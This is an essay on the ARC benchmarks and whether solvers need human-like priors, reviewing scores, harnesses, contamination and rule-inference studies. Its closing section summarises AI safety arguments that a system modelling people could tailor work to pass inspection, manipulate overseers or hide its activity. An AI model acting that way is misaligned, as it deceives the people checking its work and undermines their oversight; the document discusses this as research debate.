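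*Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that this approach is competitive with others on ARC, particularly when it combines several predictions and uses more computation at test time. But a U-Net on its own solved only three of 400 puzzles in Liao and Gu's test. The two systems differ in their training data, augmentation and handling of grid sizes, so one cannot attribute the gap to any single factor. Still, the comparison suggests that the assumptions in a standard vision network are not enough when it has only one puzzle to learn from.

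### Later versions

Work in 2026 has made these networks simpler without adding knowledge about the world. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) introduce STRM, a network that replaces TRM's answer and working state with a single state. Some parts of this state change quickly and others slowly, and the network reads its answer only from the slow parts. Glass and colleagues report that STRM beat TRM's published results by 5.4 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 points on ARC-AGI-2, which would put it at about 50% and 8.3%.

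They argue that TRM's two states mainly help to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones, and that slow updates can do this too. For ARC, they compared their results with TRM's published scores instead of running it again under the same conditions, as they did for Sudoku and mazes, so other differences in training may explain part of the gain. A preference for answers that build up slowly does not involve objects, numbers or agents, so if it accounts for the improvement, some of the assumptions that help with ARC are not specifically human.

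None of this has brought a comparable improvement on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, HRM, TRM and STRM all score below 10% there, although ordinary people without training could solve every task. NVARC scored 24% in the 2025 competition with a system built on a pretrained model.

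## Large models that take their priors from human data

Since NVARC's win in 2025, general-purpose commercial models have raised the best score on ARC-AGI-2 to above 95%. Their developers trained them on huge amounts of text, code and images, most of it made by people, and did not follow Chollet's advice to hard-code core knowledge. If these models use assumptions about objects, numbers and shapes, they learned them. This is strong evidence against the build-in claim but much weaker evidence about the match claim, because data made by people may contain people's assumptions.

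### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 within the organisers' cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained it on the public training puzzles. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version.

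o3 was an early reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Language models without this stage had done badly on ARC for years, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the ones available in March 2026 still did. Training on a great deal of human text was therefore not enough. Pretraining may have supplied suitable assumptions that the models could apply only by working through a puzzle in steps. The additional training that reasoning models receive could also have taught them new assumptions, and the scores can't separate the two.

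The table below gives some of the 2026 scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, which covers models released up to 20 November.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
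| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The results in the first two columns refute the build-in claim if it means that a solver needs hard-coded priors to succeed at ARC. They don't refute the weaker claim that hard-coding saves data and computation. Chollet and colleagues reported some costs from late 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per task. The company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 per task, with a program that made the model repeatedly check and revise its answers. NVARC solved 24% at $0.20 per task. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the remaining gap in accuracy was mainly an engineering problem, but that closing the gap in efficiency would take new scientific ideas.

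Even researchers who still search for explicit programs have started to work without hand-written grid languages. Chollet and colleagues describe SOAR, a system by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer that trains a language model on records of its own searches for ARC programs. It improved the results of openly available models by up to 52% without a language designed for ARC. Another entrant, Jeremy Berman, had a language model write and revise candidate rules in ordinary English. His solver therefore expresses its rules in a language that humans made and that has words for objects, symmetry and counting.

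### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be much harder for these models. It consists of 135 small games, each played on a 64×64 grid in 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. The player is not told the rules or the goal and has to infer both by trying things. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes win it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

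The designers tried to keep everything but core knowledge out of the games. They banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also required every game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. They compared games within the set by description length, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

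The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the score depends on the number of moves a player needs. For each level, the human's number of moves is divided by the model's, and the result is squared and capped at 1. The human in this comparison is the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 10 moves, a model that needs 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A model can therefore score low by using many moves as well as by failing the level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games.

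When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it can refer back to later. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long records.

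OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness of the time deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Chollet accepted such settings as fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he allows general settings that every customer can use but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark.

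The last column of the table therefore mixes different conditions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that results may come from either harness, and GPT-6's 99.95% fits the Provider Adapter result. More importantly for the argument about priors, a model with unchanged weights gained 37 percentage points from better memory. Joffe and Eliasmith took language models' low scores on the older puzzles as a sign of deficient core knowledge. On ARC-AGI-3, the same inference would have been wrong, because the problem was memory rather than a missing prior.

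In tests of these games with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had written by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. This bears directly on the build-in claim, because knowledge that people write in after studying one problem may be useless for the next. Something similar but less extreme happened to Icecuber and FairlySymbolic.

According to ARC Prize, Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic model, wrote the mechanics as logical rules, and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. Chollet had expected people to design languages like this. It isn't clear how much the shorthand contributed to the score, but Astra evidently didn't need a person to supply it. Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

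### Knowledge coverage and contamination

The organisers of ARC do not regard the high scores on its first two versions as proof of human-like reasoning. Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that a reasoning model can reliably handle a kind of task if its training data cover the domain well and its answers can be checked automatically. They hold that human reasoning does not depend on domain knowledge in this way. On this view, a high score on ARC mainly shows that the developers' training data had come to cover ARC.

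ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are unusually easy to cover with synthetic training puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeat the process, which can produce millions of puzzles. Keeping the official test puzzles secret gives little protection, because a hidden puzzle designed the same way as the public ones will probably resemble one of the generated puzzles.

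The organisers believe something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Their evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons for longer. The prompt contained grids of integers and did not mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours used for those numbers in ARC.

This is convincing evidence that the model had trained on material about ARC, but much weaker evidence that the training explains the score. The colour code appears in public code and papers, so a model could have learned it from general web data without seeing any generated puzzles. Chollet and colleagues admit that they cannot measure how much the effect helps. They also note that the semi-private puzzles may have leaked through the commercial companies' servers.

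The November scores partly fit the coverage argument. Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games rely on much the same priors. If training had given the model a general ability to apply core knowledge, one might expect more of that ability to carry over to the games. But the games also require exploration, a long memory and efficient play, so the gap doesn't show that the model had only learned ARC's puzzle format.

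A defender of the models can reply that learning from a wide range of data is a good way to acquire priors, and children may acquire some of theirs that way too. The organisers publish the training puzzles partly to teach the priors, so they have little reason to object that o3 learned from those puzzles.

The reply works for general experience but less well for millions of puzzles generated to resemble the test. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, a model that needed millions of similar puzzles would count as less intelligent than a person who solves the same test after seeing a few, however the model got its knowledge. This doesn't affect the claim that priors must be built in, because training supplied what Chollet wanted programmers to write, whether it used general experience or generated puzzles.

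ARC-AGI-3 could have settled whether reasoning models need training data that cover a domain, because its designers wanted games that nobody could prepare for. The best score rose from below 1% to almost 100% in less than six months. The newer models may be able to adapt to domains that their data don't cover. Developers could also have generated games like the 25 public ones and trained on those, because a game automatically shows whether a player has succeeded. Without access to the training data, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The coverage argument will remain difficult to test until its supporters say in advance which domains a given model's data cover.

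Neither explanation would test the match claim, because people made the internet, the public ARC puzzles and the games, and any puzzles a model generates from them will tend to follow the same conventions. A fair test would need a solver that does equally well after learning only from data that people had no part in making. The small networks trained from random weights come closer to this than the large models do, but they still learn from puzzles that people designed.

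### How human data can pass on a bias

Small-scale experiments from 2022 show how descriptions can change what a learner assumes. In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases in Machines*, Sreejan Kumar and colleagues trained neural networks to play a game in which the player uncovers the tiles of a grid one at a time to find a hidden pattern. Some of the networks were also trained to predict a numerical representation of a description of the pattern.

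Networks trained alongside descriptions written by people played more like people than those trained alongside artificial descriptions without the same abstract concepts. Similarly, programs from a system that could turn recurring pieces into new instructions, as DreamCoder does, made the networks more human-like than programs limited to the original instructions did. Kumar and colleagues concluded that abstraction was the important factor. A person who calls a pattern "a diagonal line" has compressed it in a particular way, and training a network to predict that description pushes it towards the same compression.

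This makes it plausible, but far from proven, that large models absorb human assumptions along with human language. Kumar's networks were tiny, and their training paired each description with the pattern it described, whereas most text on the internet has no such pairing.

*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* shows why it is risky to infer a learner's assumptions from its success. Kumar and colleagues tested people and neural networks on two sets of grids in a similar game. Abstract rules generated the first set. The second was generated without those rules but had closely matching statistics, such as which tiles tended to appear together. People did better on the first set, while common types of neural network typically did better on the second. A network could therefore become reasonably good at the rule-based game while relying mainly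 on the statistics the rules produce. The result is now out of date as a description of machines, but the method of removing a rule while preserving its statistics would still be useful for testing current models.

In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023), Suvir Mirchandani and colleagues gave language models ARC tasks as plain text, without training them on ARC first. The best model solved 85 of the 800 public tasks, a low score by today's standards. When they replaced the symbols for the colours with tokens chosen at random from the model's vocabulary, so that a cell might contain an unrelated fragment of a word, the model solved roughly half as many tasks.

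The model could not have got those answers by recalling what the digits usually mean, or by recognising a familiar ARC grid as text. Some of its ability must have come from a general tendency to continue patterns, whatever the symbols. This tendency resembles the broad preference for simplicity that Goldblum and colleagues found in language models, and is much less specifically human than any prior on Chollet's list. The other half of the score depended on familiar symbols. The experiment doesn't show how much today's reasoning models rely on each.

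### Mistaking new games for old ones

Models' mistakes are the clearest evidence that they bring particular human material to a task. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by two models from the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote down a winning strategy for every game, AI coding tools compared the models' recorded reasoning with that strategy, and a person checked the findings.

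Both models repeatedly explained new games as versions of familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and Breakout. In ls20, a game that depends on combinations of keys, GPT-5.5 wrote that "it could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle" (quoted in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*). The game only looked like Breakout, but the model then used moves to test Breakout's rules.

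The models acquired these priors from people, who invented Breakout and wrote about it. The priors are not core knowledge, and ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately made them useless. Human data evidently passes on conventions and popular culture as well as assumptions about objects and space, and a model may apply the wrong kind. A person who grew up with arcade games might do the same. The Decoder thinks that someone who knew Breakout would almost never make this mistake, but ARC Prize's analysis covers only the models.

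In a game called ar25, where movements are mirrored, Opus 4.7 recognised the mirroring by its fourth step and completed the first level. GPT-5.5 also mentioned the mirroring, but kept returning to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi without settling on an explanation. According to ARC Prize, Opus tends to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 has trouble committing to any. A model therefore needed to choose the right concept over the alternatives, as well as have it available.

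The harness may have caused some of these failures. OpenAI points out that a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work out the game again each time, which could explain why GPT-5.5 kept reopening questions it had nearly answered. This loss is a weaker explanation for why Breakout came up in the models' reasoning at all. ARC Prize also had to use a different test mode to get descriptions of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so those descriptions do not come from the runs that produced its official score.

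In the study's most common failure, which was unrelated to arcade games, the models identified what a move did but not what it was for. In a game called cd82, Opus had found by its sixth step that one key rotated a container and another poured or dipped paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to reproduce a target picture by turning the container and dipping it.

In another game, ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 moves with the mistaken theory that clicking teleported the character it was controlling. The level could still be completed this way. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept its theory, clicked on the targets to fill them, and never recovered.

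## Whether a correct answer comes from the rule people see

Opus completed a level of ka59 while wrong about what clicking did. A solver can also produce a correct grid from a wrong rule on ARC's static tasks, because the scoring checks only the output. Someone who teaches a machine by demonstration wants it to handle later inputs too, and one correct grid is limited evidence that it will. The claim that a solver with human priors will read demonstrations as people do therefore needs evidence about the rules solvers use as well as their scores.

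### How well people solve the puzzles

The best human figures for the original puzzles come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,729 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Most participants got five puzzles, chosen at random from either the 400 training puzzles or the 400 public evaluation puzzles. About ten to twelve people tried each puzzle. After each attempt, participants learned only whether it was right.

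| Attempts allowed | Training puzzles solved | Evaluation puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

About a quarter of the people who worked on evaluation puzzles did not finish the experiment. Counting everything they skipped as failed would lower the 64.2% success rate to 55.9%, and counting it as solved would raise it to 68.9%. A third of participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none. Even so, 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person.

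These participants presumably had whatever core knowledge people share, but they got more than half of the evaluation puzzles wrong on their first attempt, so sharing priors with a puzzle's author doesn't guarantee the right answer.

Many mistakes were close to correct. Around 70% of wrong answers had the right height and width, and on average, 19% of the cells in those answers were wrong. About one wrong answer in ten was a copy of a grid already on the screen, usually the test input. A second attempt increased the number of evaluation puzzles solved by about a quarter, so people could often correct a slip or try another rule once they knew their first answer was wrong.

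ARC-AGI-2 includes only puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Participants had one attempt at each game and earned $5 for every game they finished, on top of about $130 for a 90-minute session. ARC Prize revised or dropped games that proved too hard, and at least two people finished each of the others.

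ARC Prize calls the games "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least one person finished each one. On the 25 public games, people completed the whole game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). In ka59, three of ten people finished, two completed only the first level, as Opus did, and three completed none. ARC Prize has since made its scoring less demanding by comparing a model with the median player on each level instead of the second-best.

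### How far people agree on a rule

*Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether one person could explain an ARC rule to another in words. A "describer" saw the demonstrations of a training puzzle and wrote instructions. A "builder", who never saw the demonstrations, used the instructions to draw the output for a new input. The study had 323 participants, and at least one description worked for 354 of the 400 puzzles.

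This is good evidence that people can share an interpretation of most puzzles, but the study was designed to collect successes. Describers could read earlier descriptions of the same puzzle, and their own descriptions counted only if they could also draw the right output, which they did about 75% of the time. Builders succeeded only about half the time. A builder could fail because they had understood a different rule, because the instructions were vague, or because they made a careless mistake.

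Describers seldom gave only a procedure. They told the builder what to look for and how to check the result about as often as they said what to do, and they also restated steps in other words. Only 5% of the object operations they described were physical interactions, such as one object bumping into another. Most were changes to a picture, which fits the earlier finding that many ARC tasks have little to do with how infants expect objects to behave.

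None of these studies measures how often two people infer different rules from the same demonstrations. The closest figure comes from ConceptARC, whose tasks Moskvichev and colleagues deliberately made easy. It has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and each task has three test inputs, for a total of 480 inputs. Since each concept appears in many settings, a solver that relies on a shortcut should fail some of the tasks.

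The participants in that study also wrote down their rules, which Beger, Yi and colleagues later sorted into three groups in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). Intended rules use the concept the designers had in mind, unintended rules fit every demonstration in some other way, and wrong rules do not fit the demonstrations. Of the classifiable rules behind correct answers, 91% were intended, 4% unintended and 5% wrong. The true rate of disagreement could be higher, since nobody collected rules for the 27% of answers that were incorrect.

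Even experts can extend the same rule differently beyond what the demonstrations show. In one ARC task, every grid is 3×3 and each row has one grey cell, whose position determines the row's new colour. Michael Hodel and Michael Moffitt have each written programs that generate further examples of ARC tasks. For this task, Moffitt's program generates only 3×3 grids. Hodel's also generates wider ones, dividing each row into three regions and choosing the row's colour by which region contains the grey cell.

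Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) point out in *PotARCin* that a solver would have little reason to infer Hodel's version from the original grids. When they had language models write programs for the ARC training tasks, only about 3% of the programs passed on Hodel's broader sets of examples. "The intended rule" therefore has a clear meaning only for inputs fairly similar to the demonstrations.

### The rules that models state

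In the 2025 study, Beger and colleagues also gave the 480 ConceptARC test inputs to three reasoning models. The models saw each puzzle as text, with a number for each colour, or as an image, and had to give a rule and an output grid. The table shows the results when the models could write and run Python code. The last three columns give the percentage of correct grids that came with each kind of rule. For people, these columns leave out rules the researchers could not classify.

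| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
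| People, images | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

Without Python, all three models did slightly better on text (77.1% for o3) but got only 4% to 6% of the image puzzles right.

On text, o3 scored a little higher than people but was about five times as likely as they were to reach a correct grid by an unintended rule. It also stated unintended rules for 52% of the grids it got wrong. Of its roughly 137 unintended rules, about 76 came with a correct grid, so checking only the output, as ARC does, would have missed more than half of them.

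Many unintended rules used the numbers that stand for colours, though these numbers are meant to be arbitrary. In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fit all the demonstrations but gave a wrong test output. Overall, the models' rules mentioned cells, rows and values more often than people's rules did, and objects and shapes less often. Beger and colleagues call this comparison preliminary because they chose the word lists by hand.

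Other shortcuts were harder to catch. In one task, Claude had to find the bottom shape in an overlapping pile. It chose the colour that filled the smallest fraction of its bounding box, the tightest rectangle around it. This gives the right answer on every test input for that task because a covered shape has fewer visible cells. It would fail if the bottom shape were solid and only slightly covered while another shape had many gaps of its own.

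When the tasks were shown as images, the models' scores understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of the test inputs but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object.

### Two rules that agree on the test

In one ConceptARC task, the solver sees a row of colours and has to give the one in the middle. Claude's rule, which produced the correct test answer, was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by number, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one.

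The rows below are a simplified version of this task, written with ARC's colour numbers.

| | Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 1 5 1 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Demonstration 2 | 2 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 8 3 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Test input | 3 5 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Further input | 5 8 3 | 8 | 5 |

In the first row, 5 is the only colour that appears once. In the other rows, every colour appears once, so Claude's rule returns the second smallest number, which happens to be in the middle in every row except the last. The further input has the same three colours as the test input in a different order. This changes the middle colour, but Claude's rule does not depend on order, so it still gives 5.

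Claude's rule would be longer than "take the middle colour" in almost any sensible language, so a reliable preference for short rules should have prevented this mistake. Avoiding it required only a way to refer to positions in a row, not human priors. Either Claude lacked this preference, or it never considered the shorter rule.

### Whether the stated rules are the real ones

A model's explanation may not describe how it found its answer. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each output grid matched the stated rule. When tasks were presented as text, the grid matched the rule in 98% of o3's answers, 95% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's.

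A match between a model's grid and its stated rule is only weak evidence that the model used that rule, because a different rule could produce the same grid. A correct grid is weak evidence of the intended rule for the same reason. Wrong grids are more informative. When an unintended rule predicts a particular mistake and the model makes it, the model probably used that rule or a similar one. o3 gave about 61 wrong grids with unintended rules, and its grids nearly always matched its stated rules, so it probably did use at least some of those unintended rules.

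The models' rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the text puzzles three times without Python, each model gave the same kind of rule in all three runs only about 55% of the time. o3's grids were more consistent, with all three right or all three wrong on 81% of the puzzles. It may therefore be misleading to speak of *the* rule that a model infers from a set of demonstrations.

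Another objection is that people use shortcuts too. The study found some, and it may have missed others, because the researchers could not classify 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those were unintended, people's rate of unintended rules would be 22%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the unclassified rules make the size of the difference uncertain. Sorting the rules also took judgement, which adds to the uncertainty. On a sample of 192, pairs of researchers agreed 85% of the time.

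People also saw the puzzles as pictures, which gave them no reason to sort colours by number. No one has tested whether people would find the same shortcuts in grids of digits. o3 used unintended rules about as often with images as with text, which suggests that the digits don't fully explain why it used them. But it could use Python to turn the images back into numbers. Without Python, it got only 27 image puzzles right, too few for a useful comparison.

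Beger and colleagues reply that the objection misses their point. Others had taken high scores on grids of digits as proof that models reason with human-like abstractions, and that conclusion doesn't follow, whatever people would do with the same digits. This reply seems right. For the instruction claim, however, we need to compare what a person means by a demonstration with what the machine infers from it, and the person will usually be looking at a picture.

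### Mistakes by children, adults and models

If models shared people's priors, we might expect them to make similar mistakes. LeGris and colleagues compared people's wrong answers with those of two 2024 programs built on language models. On average, people's wrong answers and each program's differed from the correct grid in 19% of cells, but a person's and a program's wrong answers to the same puzzle differed from each other in 25%. LeGris and colleagues conclude that people and the programs make different kinds of mistakes, but they don't say how much two people's wrong answers differ from each other, so it is hard to tell whether 25% is a lot. Copying is a clearer difference, since it made up 9% to 10% of people's errors but only 2% to 4% of the programs'.

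Gustaw Opiełka and colleagues designed KidsARC to study how children approach such puzzles. According to *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, the set has 17 tasks, each with a single demonstration, on 3×3 or 5×5 grids. Young children who can't solve such a problem often copy part of it.

*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compares the errors that children, adults and language models make on letter puzzles. In a typical puzzle, abc becomes abd, and the solver has to work out what ijk becomes. Most people answer ijl, using the rule "move the last letter forward by one". A literal answer would be ijd, from the rule "change the last letter to d". Every model in the study sometimes gave literal answers, and for GPT-4o and Gemma-2 27B this was one of the most common errors. Neither the children nor the adults made it.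 Both rules fit the example, so the models and the people differed in which valid rule they preferred. The puzzles are not ARC tasks and the models are from 2024, so the result is only weak evidence about how current systems handle grids.

### Tests of newer models

Two 2026 studies test whether newer models can use a rule in more than one way, or on more than one input. Neither sorts stated rules as the 2025 study did.

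In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested five models on the 400 ARC training tasks. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs followed it, invent a valid pair, repair a broken one, and find a possible input for a given output. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles. The five models each passed every extra test on only 21% to 58% of the tasks, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new tasks the researchers wrote by hand.

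A model that fails one of five tests may still have understood the rule, and the researchers did not give the extra tests to people. For the new tasks, they checked only that at least one colleague other than the task's author could produce the right output. So it is unclear how much the score would drop for a solver that understands rules as people do.

The study also compared the models' programs with their other answers. When a program was correct but another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time on the training tasks. Beger and colleagues take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. However, the low agreement is largely built into the comparison, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The result does show that these particular mistakes came mostly from failing to apply a rule, and seldom from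 applying a different rule consistently.

The models were worst at rejecting people's wrong answers. On the new tasks, they accepted between 47% and 71% of these as following the rule. Some of the wrong answers came from colleagues who had tried to solve the task, and others from the task's author. A person's mistake often follows a plausible alternative rule, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs they marked as invalid may fit another rule consistent with the demonstrations.

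In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) increased the number of test inputs per task to ten. They generated 1,600 new tasks, each with three demonstrations, from ConceptARC's 16 concepts and tested models with public weights. The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test input for 93% of tasks but all ten for only 23%. Slips explain some of the gap, since a solver that always knew the rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would solve all ten only about 60% of the time. But testing on a single input, as in most ARC tasks, overstates how reliably a model can apply a rule.

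In the same study, Mondorf and colleagues looked for signs of shared concepts in the models' internal representations. Qwen tended to represent two tasks more similarly if they used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object. A task was closer to one with the same operation than to one with a different operation in up to 73% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. When tasks were grouped by ConceptARC's concepts instead, the figure at the same point in the network was 65%. The study did not show that Qwen relies on these groupings to solve tasks. If it does, it groups tasks somewhat differently from the people who designed the concepts.

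They also trained VARC, the vision network from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, from scratch on the new tasks. With three demonstrations per task, it solved 17.6% of the test inputs and got all ten right for 2% of tasks. With 24 demonstrations, it solved 77.4% of the inputs and got all ten right for 58% of tasks, more than any pretrained model did with three. Some of the gain may come from more training data, but the researchers had not added any knowledge of objects or numbers to the network.

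## Whether a system can have these priors without a model of people

The best ARC solvers so far learned from human text, which is as much about people as about objects and shapes. Some AI safety researchers would prefer a capable system that knows as little about people as possible. Such a system could have most of the ARC priors, since they are mainly about the world rather than people. It is harder to find a source of these priors that doesn't also contain information about people.

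### The case for leaving people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for more work on AI systems that do without models of people. Many plans for safe AI rely on such models because, as Kumar and Garrabrant write, human values are hard to specify directly, so the system has to learn what people want from what they say, do or approve of.

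Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason for leaving out human models is that they make a system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city and people inspect the design. If the system knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, the design may look good only because the system fitted it to the inspectors' judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject. Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely, because developers who keep adjusting a system until its designs pass inspection are also selecting for designs that merely look good.

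Another reason is that software has bugs. If a bug makes a system pursue some goal without limit, an abstract goal like solving puzzles seems less dangerous than the opposite of a human value. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system manipulate people or hide what it is doing. Kumar and Garrabrant also speculate that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer. They add that a system that predicts goal-seeking people might develop goal-seeking parts of its own, though they think this adds only a little risk.

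They admit that a system without human models could be hard to use, because somebody would have to turn each vague wish into an exact task, and exact specifications usually leave out something people care about. Modelling people may also be the best way to do well at many tasks. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use ARC.

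In 2020 Evan Hubinger described a version of the idea called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it isn't modelling anything else. It might still be very valuable, for example in protein folding, and should be much less able to trick people. Hubinger also warned that it could build other systems that do model the outside world, and that it couldn't help to align AI with people, so it might speed up technology without making the next AI system any safer. A STEM AI would need assumptions about objects, number and space, much like those on Chollet's list.

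*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the transcript of a debate between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Garrabrant still thought that a system that models people might spontaneously start to manipulate them, but by then he was more worried that overseers looking inside such a system would be unable to tell legitimate modelling from manipulation. By contrast, he thought they might one day be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people.

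Shah agreed that this is harder to oversee, but was more optimistic about oversight. He mainly argued that people who supervise how a system thinks inevitably teach it something about themselves, so a strict ban on human models would also rule out that safeguard. He favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, but thought a plan with very little human modelling was much less likely to succeed. Garrabrant gave such a plan a small but not negligible chance of success, and argued that it deserved more work because so few people were pursuing it.

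### What the ARC priors are about

Whether the ARC priors amount to a model of people depends partly on their content, and none of them requires knowing what people believe or want. Objectness, counting and geometry are about objects, number and space, while goal-directedness is the expectation that some things pursue goals efficiently. Chollet includes theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts to others, in his broader list of what people may know innately, but he left it out of ARC.

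Of the four priors, goal-directedness is the closest to a model of people, but a solver can often replace it with optimisation. Suppose a task shows a start cell, a target cell and a wall, and the output adds the shortest line from start to target that avoids the wall. A program can find this line by writing 0 in the start cell, 1 in every free cell that shares a side with it, 2 in every unnumbered free cell next to a 1, and so on.

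| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1 | 2 | wall | 6 | 7 |
| Middle row | 0 (start) | 1 | wall | 5 | 6 (target) |
| Bottom row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The target gets a 6, so the shortest line to it takes six steps. The program finds such a line by counting down from 6 to 0, without representing a traveller or a wish to reach the target. This supports Chollet's doubt that ARC strictly needs the prior, as does the success of CompressARC, which could not plan or simulate an agent.

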